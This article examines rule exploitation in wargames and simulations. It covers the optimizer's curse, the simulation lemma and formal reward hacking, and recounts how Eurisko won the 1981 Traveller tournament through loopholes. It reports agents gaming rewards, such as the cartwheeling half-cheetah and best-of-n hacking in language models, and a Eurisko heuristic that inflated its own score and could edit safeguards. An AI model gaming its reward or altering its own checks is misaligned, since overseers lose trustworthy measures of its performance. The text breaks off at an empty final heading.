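# Rule exploitation by human players and learning agents in military simulations and wargames

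## What wargames and military simulations are, and what counts as exploiting one

A wargame is a game in which people or programs make decisions for opposing forces, and rules or umpires decide the results. Its modern form comes from Prussia in the 1820s, where an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres as a game, or *Kriegsspiel*. The chief of the general staff introduced it to the army. Other armed forces copied the technique and use it to train officers, look for faults in plans and try out new ways of fighting.

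A simulation is a computer model that calculates movement, detection and damage over time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes live simulation, in which real people use real equipment, from virtual simulation, in which real people use simulated equipment, such as a cockpit simulator. A constructive simulation models both the forces and the people in them. It may track each ship or tank separately or combine many into one unit with a single strength value.

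NATO's handbook uses "wargame" only for games with human players, and classes a run in which an automated system makes the decisions as simulation-assisted analysis. A wider definition that covers both is more useful for studying exploits, because a naval officer and a learning program can find the same flaw in the same model.

### Kinds of game, purposes and roles

In a seminar game, experts talk through a scenario with a facilitator, make decisions and then discuss the likely consequences. Matrix games are more structured. A player proposes an action and gives several reasons why it would succeed, the others argue against it, and a short discussion leads to a ruling. Board games represent forces as counters on a map and settle fights with dice and lookup tables. The classic kriegsspiel used three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires, who told each side only what it could have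 known. In computer-run games, a simulation does the arithmetic.

A live exercise moves actual forces and equipment, so GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes exercises from wargames. The UK handbook uses the term more loosely and describes the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres between the world wars as live wargames. Large events often combine the two, with some units at sea and others simulated by computer.

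NATO divides wargames by purpose into learning games, which give players experience in making decisions, and analytic games, which give someone else information about those decisions. An analytic game may examine a plan, a piece of equipment or a concept (a proposed way of fighting). Most games do a little of both, but in 1966 the American wargamer Francis McHugh advised designers to design each game for only one of these purposes.

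Blue is the side whose plans the game tests, and Red is its opponent. The people who play Red are called the opposing force. They are distinct from a red team, which looks for flaws in a plan or concept, whether or not its members also play Red. The umpires and organisers form the control group, or white cell. They run the game, pass information to the players and may overrule the models. According to NATO, the organisers of many games also constrain the opposing force so that the game meets its objectives.

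### How a game decides what happened

Adjudication is deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions. The UK handbook describes several methods, and the main ones differ in how they would decide the outcome of, for example, a frigate firing two missiles at a destroyer.

- Rigid adjudication follows fixed rules and data. The table gives each missile a hit on a roll of six or less on a ten-sided die; the dice show four and nine, so one missile hits.
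- Free adjudication relies on the umpire's judgement. A retired captain considers the range, the heavy rain and the destroyer's alert crew, and rules that both missiles missed.
- Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules and lets the umpire change the answer. The table gives one hit, but the umpire sees that an island stood between the two ships and cancels it.

In a fourth method, consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on the outcome. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* arranges the methods by how much umpires, rather than the game system, decide the outcome, and separately by how much chance can affect it.

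The choice between rigid and free adjudication affects what a game's result can prove. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, argues that when a game strictly follows good rules, an analyst can work backwards from the outcome to look for its causes. In a freely adjudicated game, the umpires may have worked backwards too, choosing the losses that would bring about the situation the next move required. Such a game can still reveal a defect in a plan, but in Rubel's view it cannot show who would win. But under rigid adjudication, a player who finds an error in the table can exploit it repeatedly, and no one has the authority to object.

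In practice, even "rigid" games depart from their rules. *Wargaming Approaches for Varied Warfighting Functions* (2026) records a conversation among designers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre. One designer could remember only one game that had followed its rulebook exactly, and another could remember none. The designers also describe how they use computer models in games played without a computer. They run the model beforehand, turn its results into a table of more and less likely outcomes, and roll dice to select one, so any error in the model carries over into the game.

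### How a program learns to play

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the positions of the enemy units its side has detected, and selects an action, such as an order to move or fire. The simulation works out the result and returns a reward, perhaps plus ten for destroying an enemy unit and minus ten for losing one of its own. One play from the opening position to the end is an episode. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it over many episodes to increase the total reward. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) describe training "artificial commanders" this way for the US Army Research Laboratory, and note that current methods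 often need millions of simulation steps, which calls for a simulator that runs faster than real time. An officer who finds an absurd way to win may hold back out of embarrassment or professional sense, but an agent is guided only by the reward. Goecks and colleagues cite an earlier study by Walsh and colleagues, which concluded that games and command tasks differ greatly, mostly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit.

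### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a way of winning whose advantage comes from an error or omission in the rules, models or scoring and would vanish in the real situation. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how professional wargames fail, describes an example from NAVTAG, a computerised naval game that the US Navy once used as a training aid. The game normally advanced in two-minute turns but switched to thirty-second turns when missiles were in the air. One officer kept his radars off until the turns shortened. He then knew that missiles were on their way, so he switched the radars on and shot at them. A real ship that keeps its radars off is harder to find but sees less. The officer kept his ship hard to find and still learned of the attack from the change in turn length, a warning he would not have had at sea.

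He obeyed all the written rules, so he was not cheating in the ordinary sense of breaking them in secret. Weuve and colleagues use the term "degenerative strategy", borrowed from Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman, who wrote a textbook on game design, for a way of playing that wins every time. They observe that such strategies usually exploit a flaw in the design, though the designer may have had good reason to accept the flaw as a necessary simplification.

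Rubel uses "game artifact" for any defect of simulation that corrupts cause and effect in a game. An artifact becomes an exploit when a player or a training procedure finds it and relies on it to win. In one classroom game, a small Red force hit a larger Blue fleet with five successive rolls of one or two on a ten-sided die, which has a chance of about three in ten thousand. Rubel doubts that the real factors behind those dice would line up even that often, so the result may well have been an artifact. It was not an exploit, because nobody on the Red side had chosen it.

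Every model leaves things out, but an omission matters only if it bears on the question the game is meant to answer. A crude model of air combat may work well in a game about moving supplies but, as Weuve and colleagues point out, fail badly when someone borrows it for a game about air combat. The official terms "validation" and "accreditation" also apply only to a stated use. Validation is checking that a model is accurate enough for that use, and accreditation is an official decision that the model may be used for it. For learned behaviour, transfer also matters, which is how far behaviour learned in a simulation still works outside it. An exploit, by definition, does not transfer, but behaviour can fail to transfer for other reasons too.

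### Three things that look alike: an invented case

Players on the losing side tend to call any unwelcome trick unrealistic. Rubel describes a habit of "fighting the scenario", in which players object to a game's story or its list of forces as a hedge against losing. Winners are tempted to defend any trick that worked as realistic. It therefore helps to take one attack and vary only the reason it succeeds. Suppose ten Blue warships must pass through a strait, Red has forty small boats with short-range rockets, and the simulation shows six warships sunk after Red's attack.

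In the first version, the boats mingle with fishing vessels, keep radio silence and attack the fleet together at dusk from three directions. Blue's crews have a few minutes to tell attackers from fishermen, and they face more targets than they can engage. These difficulties don't come from the game's rules, so if the simulation has the speed of the boats, the range of the rockets and the time a crew needs to identify a target about right, the attackers should have the same advantage in a real strait. This is a surprising tactic that would work in war, and finding such tactics is one of the best reasons to play. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used games to work out how U-boats were attacking at night. Its staff concluded, correctly, that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy.

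Now suppose the boats attack in open water at noon and win because the simulation checks for detection only once every five minutes. A boat moving at 40 knots covers about six kilometres in that time, so the Red player starts each dash just after a check and fires the rockets before any simulated lookout can see the boats. Real lookouts watch continuously, and the attack would fail if the simulation checked continuously too. The tactic is an exploit because it works only through this error in the model.

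For the third version, suppose that part of the event uses real ships. The organisers have reserved a lane through the strait for civilian traffic and told both sides to stay out of it, but Red sends its boats down the lane. Red has broken a convention of the exercise, and the umpires have good reason to stop the attack because real vessels are nearby. However, the attack did not rely on an error in a model, and the organisers' rule would not bind a wartime enemy, so the tactic might work in a war. Blue left the lane unguarded because it trusted the organisers' promise, and in a war it could have posted a ship there. To find out whether the tactic would work, the umpires would have to replay the attack on paper with Blue free to watch the lane. Safety distances raise the same difficulty, because a rule that keeps aircraft or ships apart protects the crews but also gives an advantage to whoever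 ignores it.

Real cases are often mixtures. Boats hidden among fishing vessels may also benefit from the five-minute gap, and then the useful question is how many of the six sinkings would remain if the gap were closed.

### Why the purpose of the game matters

Suppose the six warships are sunk on the first morning of a two-week event. If the purpose is training, the control group can reasonably refloat them, because several hundred people have come to practise command and the staff would get little practice without a fleet. The reset doesn't reduce the training value as long as the staff also learns how it lost the ships.

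If the purpose is to test a concept, the sinking may be the exercise's most important result. A reset that removes it from the record, or takes away Red's boats so that the next attempt goes better, makes the test easier. Blue's later success then shows only that the concept works against an enemy that doesn't use boats. An organiser who wants both training and a test will soon face this conflict. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American event, control restored a sunken Blue fleet so that the live exercises could continue. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, conclude from this event that no one should mix a seminar game, an experiment and a live exercise. They also warn against claiming that a single wargame has validated anything.

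If the boats won by exploiting the five-minute gap, it is right to refloat the fleet and fix the model, even in a test, provided that the final report includes what happened. The umpires therefore need to know whether a win came from an exploit before they decide how to respond, and they usually have to decide within the hour.

### The parts that can be wrong

Weuve and colleagues examine ten elements of a wargame for possible failures, from its objectives to its audience. For exploits, six parts matter most.

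Written rules can contain mistakes or fail to cover a situation that a determined player then creates. Designers also rely on unwritten rules of good sportsmanship, which a player who badly wants to win may break while still obeying the written ones.

Links between models can fail even when each model is sound by itself. A federation is a set of separate simulations linked so that they share one battle. If one simulation records a ship as sunk and the message does not reach another, the ship can keep firing in the second simulation. Display errors can also do harm. Rubel gives the example of a defect that misleads Blue by showing a Red unit far from its true position.

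Weapon and sensor models reduce many factors to a few numbers. Rubel imagines an anti-ship missile that is mechanically 99% reliable but has an 80% chance of a hit in the game. The 19-point difference accounts for operator error and clever manoeuvring by the target. Because the figure is fixed, the chance of a hit is the same whether the target's captain manoeuvres brilliantly or stays still.

Scoring can reward the wrong thing even where the physics is right. Because a game ends, players have no "tomorrow" to provide for, as Rubel remarks, so they use up forces that a real commander would save. Junior officers may win the battle and ignore the wider war they have set off, because the victory conditions don't include it. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the scoring, so an agent gets no credit or penalty for anything the reward leaves out.

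The opponent may be too weak, too predictable or under orders to lose. A policy trained against one fixed script can learn that script's patterns and little else. Self-play, which trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, removes the script, but both players still use the same faulty simulation.

The last element of a wargame is the umpire, or adjudicator. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that adjudicators are dominant players rather than impartial controllers, and that the usual methods become unreliable on novel problems, where experience and data are thin. The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 shows how adjudicators can shape a result without anyone meaning to cheat. Its Blue players needed very fast decisions from the national leadership, which a small cell in the control group was playing. Under pressure from the game's directors, the cell decided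 quickly and aggressively, and Blue struck first and won decisively. The conclusion afterwards was that networks that speed up command are highly beneficial. Rubel, who chaired the college's wargaming department, considered this conclusion invalid because the national leadership in the game had been so unrealistic.

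## Why a stronger search finds more of a simulator's errors

A naval officer may play a hundred games in a simulator, while a learning agent may play a million. The simulator has the same errors for both, but the agent is much more likely to find them and build its tactics on them. The reason is mostly arithmetic and applies to any search for the best-scoring option, whether by a person, a staff or a program.

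### The best of many tries

Write a tactic's win rate in the simulator as its true win rate plus an error:

simulated value = true value + error

Suppose a simulator's errors average zero across all tactics. The expected error is then zero for a tactic picked at random, but positive for the tactic with the highest simulated value, because a tactic reaches the top partly by being good and partly by having a large positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option should, on average, turn out worse than its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased.

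Suppose that every tactic would win 50% of the time in a real war, and that the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three tactics, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, a case that the online entry *Optimizer's curse* takes from Smith and Winkler. A University of Washington table gives 1.54 for ten tactics, so the best of ten appears to win 58% of the time. For 10,000 tactics, the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give about 3.8 standard deviations, so the best tactic appears to win 69% of the time.

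Some errors of this size come from luck alone. A win rate based on 100 games has a standard deviation of 5 points when the true rate is 50%, and the analyst can remove most of that error by playing the winning tactic another 10,000 times. Replaying does not remove an error in the simulator's model, because the error recurs in every game. Similar tactics also tend to share the same model error, so 10,000 small variations on one attack give the search far fewer than 10,000 independent chances to find an error.

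In practice some tactics really are better than others, so searching helps as well as misleads. If true win rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten tactics appears to win 61% of the time and truly wins about 55%. The best of 10,000 appears to win 77% and truly wins about 64%. The longer search found a better tactic, but half of its apparent advantage is error. The Bayesian remedy proposed by Smith and Winkler would here halve that apparent advantage. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some figures in their paper, confirmed that the expected disappointment falls as the options' true values move apart.

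Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) describe a robotics version of this result, which they call the simulation optimization bias, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the best score an optimiser finds on a sample of simulated worlds is, on average, at least as high as the best score truly available. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, which is one argument for training in many randomised versions of a simulator.

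### How a rare bug becomes a habit

Other errors affect only a small part of the model but guarantee a win to anyone who reaches it. Suppose ordinary play triggers such a bug by chance once in 100,000 games. The chance of meeting it at least once in N games is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N, which is 0.1% for 100 human games and over 99.99% for a million training episodes. Over those million episodes, the agent should meet the bug about ten times.

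After each batch of episodes, the reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the actions that preceded unusually high rewards, so a bug that produced such rewards turns up more often in the next batch. This gives the algorithm more examples to learn from. If each round of training doubled the bug's frequency, seventeen rounds would take it from one game in 100,000 to every game.

An agent can encounter a bug without learning to exploit it, however. Ten lucky wins can easily get lost among half a million ordinary ones, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, note that RL often settles on mediocre policies. A better training method can then change the behaviour suddenly. Their example is the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot used as a standard test. One agent learned to cartwheel instead of run, and it outscored earlier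 agents by so much that it broke the simulator. One of the researchers who worked on it recounts in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that the team had tuned the training procedure's settings. The stronger search found a weakness that earlier agents on the same task had missed.

The calculation also understates what people can do, because they don't play at random. The NAVTAG officer who treated shorter turns as a missile warning needed to understand the rules, which didn't require playing 100,000 games. Programs can also search a rulebook deliberately, as Eurisko did before the Traveller fleet tournaments. And if a thousand cadets play a hundred games each, there is a 63% chance that at least one meets the bug, and that cadet can tell the rest.

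### How small errors add up over a game

A simulator that is almost right at every step can still be badly wrong about who wins. Let d be the largest error in its one-step predictions, measured as total variation, which is the biggest gap between the probability the simulator gives to any event at the next step and the event's real probability. If d is 0.001, no next-step probability is off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. For any fixed policy in a game of H steps, the simulated and real win probabilities differ by at most H × d.

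If the simulated battle and the real one ran side by side, with the same luck wherever possible, they would diverge at each step with a probability of at most d. Over a game of H steps, the chance that they diverge is at most H × d, and one can end in a win and the other in a loss only if they diverge. With d = 0.001 and H = 500, the bound is 0.5, so a policy that wins 90% of its simulated games might win only 40% of real ones.

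This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024) tightened it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* by observing that probability already lost to an error cannot be lost again. The two battles remain identical through all H steps with a probability of at least (1 − d)^H, so the gap is at most 1 − (1 − d)^H, or 0.39 in the example. They also construct a case that reaches this limit. In a naval version of it, a ship wins by staying afloat and is in no danger in reality, but the simulator sinks it with probability 0.001 at each step. After 500 steps, the simulator has sunk it in 39% of games. Most errors produce a gap smaller than the bound, because they partly cancel or affect events that don't decide the battle.

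When a developer chooses a policy by its simulated score, the simulator may overrate that policy and underrate a better one. By Lobel and Parr's argument, the loss compared with the best possible policy can therefore be up to twice the bound.

All of this requires d to hold on the states the policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma with the error averaged over those states. Suppose engineers compare a simulator with real exercises and find that d is 0.0001 in every situation human players reach. The bound over 500 steps is then 0.05. But suppose a learned policy spends 50 of its steps at the edge of the map, where nobody has sailed and d is 0.02. Those steps alone add 50 × 0.02 = 1 to the bound, which is then too loose to rule out any result.

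Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same point about simulators learned from data. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which an agent can learn to visit repeatedly. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound with a separate term for the distance between the policy under test and the policy that supplied the data. That term grows as the learned tactics become more original.

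### Errors in the dynamics, the reward and the opponent

The calculation so far covers errors in the dynamics, the rules that turn one state into the next, but the reward can also be wrong. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes, splits the gap between simulated and real value into transition errors and reward errors at each step.

Transition errors add up faster than reward errors over a long game. In a 500-step game with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, a reward error of at most 0.001 per step puts the total off by at most half a point. A transition error of 0.001 can put the total off by about 125 points under the original lemma, because an early wrong transition affects every later reward. The survey of model-based RL concludes that reward errors are less severe than transition errors, which is true when the reward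 is nearly right everywhere. But a score that leaves out fuel or civilian deaths is wrong by the full amount they should have counted.

To the learning agent, a fixed opponent is part of the dynamics, because the opponent's choices help determine the next state. Suppose the physics is perfect, but at each decision the scripted Red commander has a one-in-ten chance of doing something a real one would not. Then d is 0.1 at every such decision, and after 20 decisions the tighter bound is 0.88, which is nearly useless. An accurate model of ships and missiles therefore gives little assurance about a policy trained against only one opponent.

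A simulator's observations can also be wrong. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a separate term for this error, because a policy that receives different sensor readings chooses different actions. An engineer has to look for each of these errors separately, since a perfect radar model doesn't correct a bad score.

### What counts as reward hacking

"Specification gaming" is a broad, informal term for behaviour that meets the literal terms of a task but misses the designer's purpose. The AI company DeepMind keeps a list of examples that includes the cartwheeling half-cheetah. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the faulty specification is a reward, and researchers have defined it formally.

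Skalse and colleagues compare a proxy reward, which the agent receives, with a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Let J be the average total reward that a policy earns. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies A and B such that

J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B).

In their example, a robot should clean three rooms, each truly worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores one point and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores zero, although the true values are one and two. If the proxy counts two of the three rooms, it never scores a truly worse result above a better one.

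That lucky case depends on the robot having only a short list of fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any simplified score is therefore hackable. But their strict definition counts a trivial reversal in the ranking as much as a disastrous one, and they stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice, since training may never find the bad policy.

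Skalse and colleagues vary only the reward and keep the dynamics fixed. The inequality applies equally well to a faulty simulator if J_proxy is the win rate in the simulator and J_true is the win rate in the war. An exploit raises J_proxy without raising J_true as much.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a narrower definition. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy produces. This excludes scores that were poor measures from the start. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. An agent that does worse than it could have, but at least as well as the base policy, has not hacked the reward.

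### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Searching harder with a wrong score does not always lead to worse choices. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. A simulator that overrates every tactic by eight points still ranks them correctly, so more searching will not make the choice worse. It does harm only when the errors favour the options the search tends to select.

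Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse a simple search called best-of-n, in which a program generates n candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, as the search gets stronger the true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, falls and then rises, or rises and then falls. They call the turning point in the last case the hacking threshold.

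A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the rise and fall comes about. The original concerns a language model's answers, but the numbers serve equally well for tactics. A player uses tactic A in 49% of games, B in 49% and C in 2%. Their true win rates are 90%, 60% and 40%, and the simulator scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The simulator is right about A and B, which make up nearly all of the player's games, and the correlation between score and true value is 0.88. It is wrong about the rare tactic C. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives the following averages:

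| Tactics sampled | Chance of choosing C | Simulated score | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 74.3% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 84.4% |
| 19 | 32% | 0.63 | 74.1% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 46.6% |

At first the search mostly replaces B with A, and the player improves. After four samples, replacing B with A adds little more, and further searching mostly finds C. The simulated score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score gets no warning.

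The table also shows that overoptimization starts at different points under two definitions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as a regime in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward, which starts at the fifth sample. Under the definition used by Laidlaw and colleagues, it starts at the nineteenth, when the player falls below the original 74.3%.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that, for language models, the gap between proxy and true reward grows along predictable curves as optimisation gets stronger. Researchers can measure these curves because they can obtain the true reward or at least imitate it. A wargamer has no comparable measure of the outcome of a war, so knowing that a threshold exists is not enough to locate it.

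### When a better simulator or more caution helps

This is largely an argument for better simulators. If the error in the first example falls from 5 points to 1, the best of 10,000 worthless tactics looks like 54% instead of 69%. The bound H × d shrinks in proportion to d. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that directly transferring the simulator's best policy cannot efficiently get closer to the real optimum than roughly the size of the simulator's error. It also shows that a learner can get past this limit by using the simulator to learn how to explore, then finishing its learning in the real world. This method suits a robot arm much better than a fleet, because the arm can practise in the real world.

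Gradual improvement works less well against rare bugs. If a simulator has twenty bugs that let a player win and its engineers remove nineteen, a million episodes will still almost certainly turn up the last one. Improvements help only if they cover the states that the learned policy goes on to visit. Dann and colleagues therefore use one program to adjust the simulator while another searches for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most. In their experiments, this cut prediction errors in the strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance. The method needs real outcomes to compare with the predictions. Engineers can collect those outcomes for a vehicle or a radar, but hardly for a war between two fleets.

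The other remedy is to penalise unfamiliar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, when the proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. In the example of the three tactics, always playing C gives a proxy gain of 1.25 and a penalty of 3.35, because the player would use C fifty times as often as before. Always playing A gives a gain of 0.97 and a penalty of only 0.49. An optimiser that subtracts the penalty chooses A, and the formula guarantees that the true win rate will rise.

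The guarantee requires the correlation to be known. It also requires that the new policy do only things the base policy sometimes does, because otherwise χ² becomes infinite. The proof covers only errors in the reward and takes the dynamics as given. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by optimising against the worst proxy with a given correlation. For errors in the dynamics, a common method is to train several models and distrust them where they disagree, but this doesn't help with an omission that all the models share.

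The penalty worked where its conditions roughly held. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on a traffic simulator where a few automated cars shared the road with human drivers. The proxy was average speed, and the true aim was short journeys. Without a penalty, the true score fell from −2.28 to −57.38 because the cars held up traffic on the slip roads to keep the motorway fast. With a penalty on unfamiliar states and actions, it improved to −1.15, close to the −0.93 of an agent trained on the true reward. Penalising only unfamiliar actions was less reliable and brought no improvement in two other tasks, because small changes in action can lead to very different states over time.

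In their pandemic simulation, staying close to familiar behaviour prevented the hack, but it also prevented most of the possible improvement. The base policy scored −12.26, the best penalised policy −10.24 and an agent trained on the true reward −2.65. A wargamer who hopes to find surprising tactics faces the same problem. In the invented strait, boats that hide among fishing vessels and boats that exploit the five-minute detection gap might be equally rare in human play, and the penalty would discourage both.

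## Exploiting written rules: Eurisko and the Traveller fleet tournaments

In July 1981, Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, won a wargame tournament with a fleet designed by Eurisko, a computer program he had written. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The game, Trillion Credit Squadron, was a hobby game about battles between fleets of spaceships, which Game Designers' Workshop (GDW) sold as part of its *Traveller* series. It has little to do with real navies, but written records of the loopholes in its rules and a draft of the fixes survive, which is rare for professional wargames.

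### The game and its battle rules

Each player has a trillion credits to design and build a fleet before the tournament. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, counts about 50 design choices per ship, such as armour, engines and weapons, with roughly ten values each, and up to 100 different ships in a fleet. More than a hundred pages of rules set the costs and limits. In the forum post *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, collins355 reproduces the fleet list, and a reply quotes the entry requirements. The fleet could have at most 200 pilots and had to be able to travel a set distance between stars. Ships holding at least 10% of the fleet's fuel had to be able to refuel at a gas giant.

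In battle, each side divides its ships between a front line, which fights, and a reserve. Players roll two six-sided dice to determine whether a shot hits, whether it gets through the target's defences and how much damage it does. High rolls hit, but lower damage rolls do more damage, so armour protects a ship by adding to the damage roll. Players decide little beyond which ships to put in the line and what to shoot at. Lenat calls most of the battles "tactically trivial", because the designs of the two fleets largely determine the result.

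According to Lenat, GDW's own designers had built a detailed linear programming model to find the best fleet, and its results convinced them that the best fleet had about twenty giant ships. Linear programming assumes that twice as much of something is worth twice as much. That assumption fails when damage comes in steps or when a ship can't be hit, which may be why the model did not find the winning designs.

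### How Eurisko worked

Lenat typed in 146 concepts, from missiles and armour to the idea of a game. Each concept was a record with named slots. The record for the energy gun, for example, pointed to the dice rolls the gun needed to hit, and a slot called Worth rated the gun's usefulness from 0 to 1,000. Eurisko's heuristics, or rules of thumb, were records too, with slots for their conditions and actions, so one heuristic could examine and change another just as it could change a ship. In one case, Eurisko generalized a successful heuristic by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version was useless, so Eurisko deleted it and added a heuristic against that kind of change.

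For the fleet, Lenat supplied a conventional starting design of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with moderate armour and one huge gun. Eurisko then repeated a cycle:

1. It changed the number, size or equipment of the ships and discarded any fleet that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets and listed the differences between the winner and the loser.
3. It framed several general design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles.
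4. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and let them fight.

The surviving rules guided the next round of changes. The changes were random at first but soon began to favour more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. The Worth of the energy gun fell from 500 to 100 because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to it. Eurisko also developed the general heuristic that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not at it.

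*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson 1984), an article based partly on an interview with Lenat, puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. Lenat (1982) reports about 500 hours of computing, and the 1983 paper reports 1,300. For 10,000 battles, that works out to three to eight minutes each, which agrees with Lenat's statement that a battle took between two and thirty minutes.

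Eurisko's own scoring also had a loophole. One of the first heuristics it created quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999, and Lenat could not see why it scored so highly. The heuristic waited for other parts of the program to make a highly rated conjecture, then added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit the whole program, including any safeguard, so Lenat finally moved a small part of the code where they could not edit it.

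### The fleet of 1981

The winning fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five were Eurisko-class, an 11,100-ton missile ship with thick armour and weak engines, built into a hollowed-out asteroid that served as a cheap hull. The other 21 were four tankers, four ships with a large gun for killing big opponents, three ships with a different large gun for killing very small ones, seven small, fast "lifeboats" and three fighters. The listed prices of all 96 ships add up to about 1.23 trillion credits, which is over the budget, so the list probably leaves out a discount for building many copies of one design.

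Most opponents brought about twenty ships with light armour and one huge gun each. Lenat describes a typical battle round by round:

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

A fifth exchange finished the opponent. In the first exchange, each of the opponent's ships sank 0.75 ships on average and each of Eurisko's sank 0.05, so the opponent's ships were about 14 times as deadly. But in *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among *Traveller* players, Pete points to Lanchester's law, a simple model of combat in which a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Eurisko had 4.8 times as many ships, and 4.8 squared is about 23, enough to outweigh the opponent's 14-fold advantage. On this reading, much of the win came from an ordinary numerical advantage that the other players had overlooked. Pete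 accepts this part of the fleet as within the spirit of the rules.

### The rules the fleet relied on

Other parts of the design depended on details of the rules that make no sense as a picture of a battle.

Under the rules, missile launchers reloaded automatically and never ran out, and the missiles had no cost or weight. A ship could therefore replace its one big gun with dozens of missile batteries without setting aside space for ammunition.

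Under the damage rules, when a ship had several batteries of one weapon, a hit destroyed one battery. If it had only one, a hit lowered that battery's strength by one step. A player in *HG Starships*, a 1995 mailing-list discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues, adds that the defender chose which weapon took the hit. Besides its many missile batteries, each Eurisko-class ship had one laser battery of strength three and one energy battery of strength four, so these two could absorb seven weapon hits before the ship lost a missile battery. Lenat confirms that the lone laser was there only to absorb damage.

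Modifiers for size and speed could raise the roll needed to hit a small, fast ship above 12, the most that two dice can show, making the ship impossible to hit. Eurisko discovered this by accident when the only survivor of an otherwise terrible fleet was a lifeboat that the enemy shot at round after round without effect. The rules also allowed quick repairs in the reserve, so a losing player could leave one lifeboat in the line, withdraw and repair everything else, and start the battle again. The opponent in the 1981 final also had many heavily armoured ships, but no lifeboat and nothing that could destroy one. When Lenat explained the tactic, the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

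**Crews.** A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Lenat says that Eurisko therefore put 101 people on ships that needed 99, so the first crew hit left 100, which was still enough. However, the published fleet list gives the main class a crew of 131 and lists no crew of 101. Lenat may have simplified the example or taken it from another design.

The ships reached the battle on fuel from tanks they could drop before fighting. One of the players in *HG Starships* noticed that none of the ships could travel home without the tanks. This did not disadvantage Lenat, because the tournament game ended with the battle.

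Exploits are harder to identify here than in a naval game, because there is no real space war to test whether the advantage would hold. The rules can still be compared with the fictional world they are meant to describe. Another *Traveller* rulebook gave a missile a weight of 50 kilograms, so weightless missiles were an error by the game's own standards. The lifeboat is an equally clear case, because no commander would expect one small boat to hold off a fleet while the rest of its side made repairs. Lenat calls the discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" and sees little use for them in real naval design. Players in *HG Starships* doubted that the fleet would have won even in another *Traveller* campaign, whose referee had changed many of the rules.

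### Housman's draft repairs

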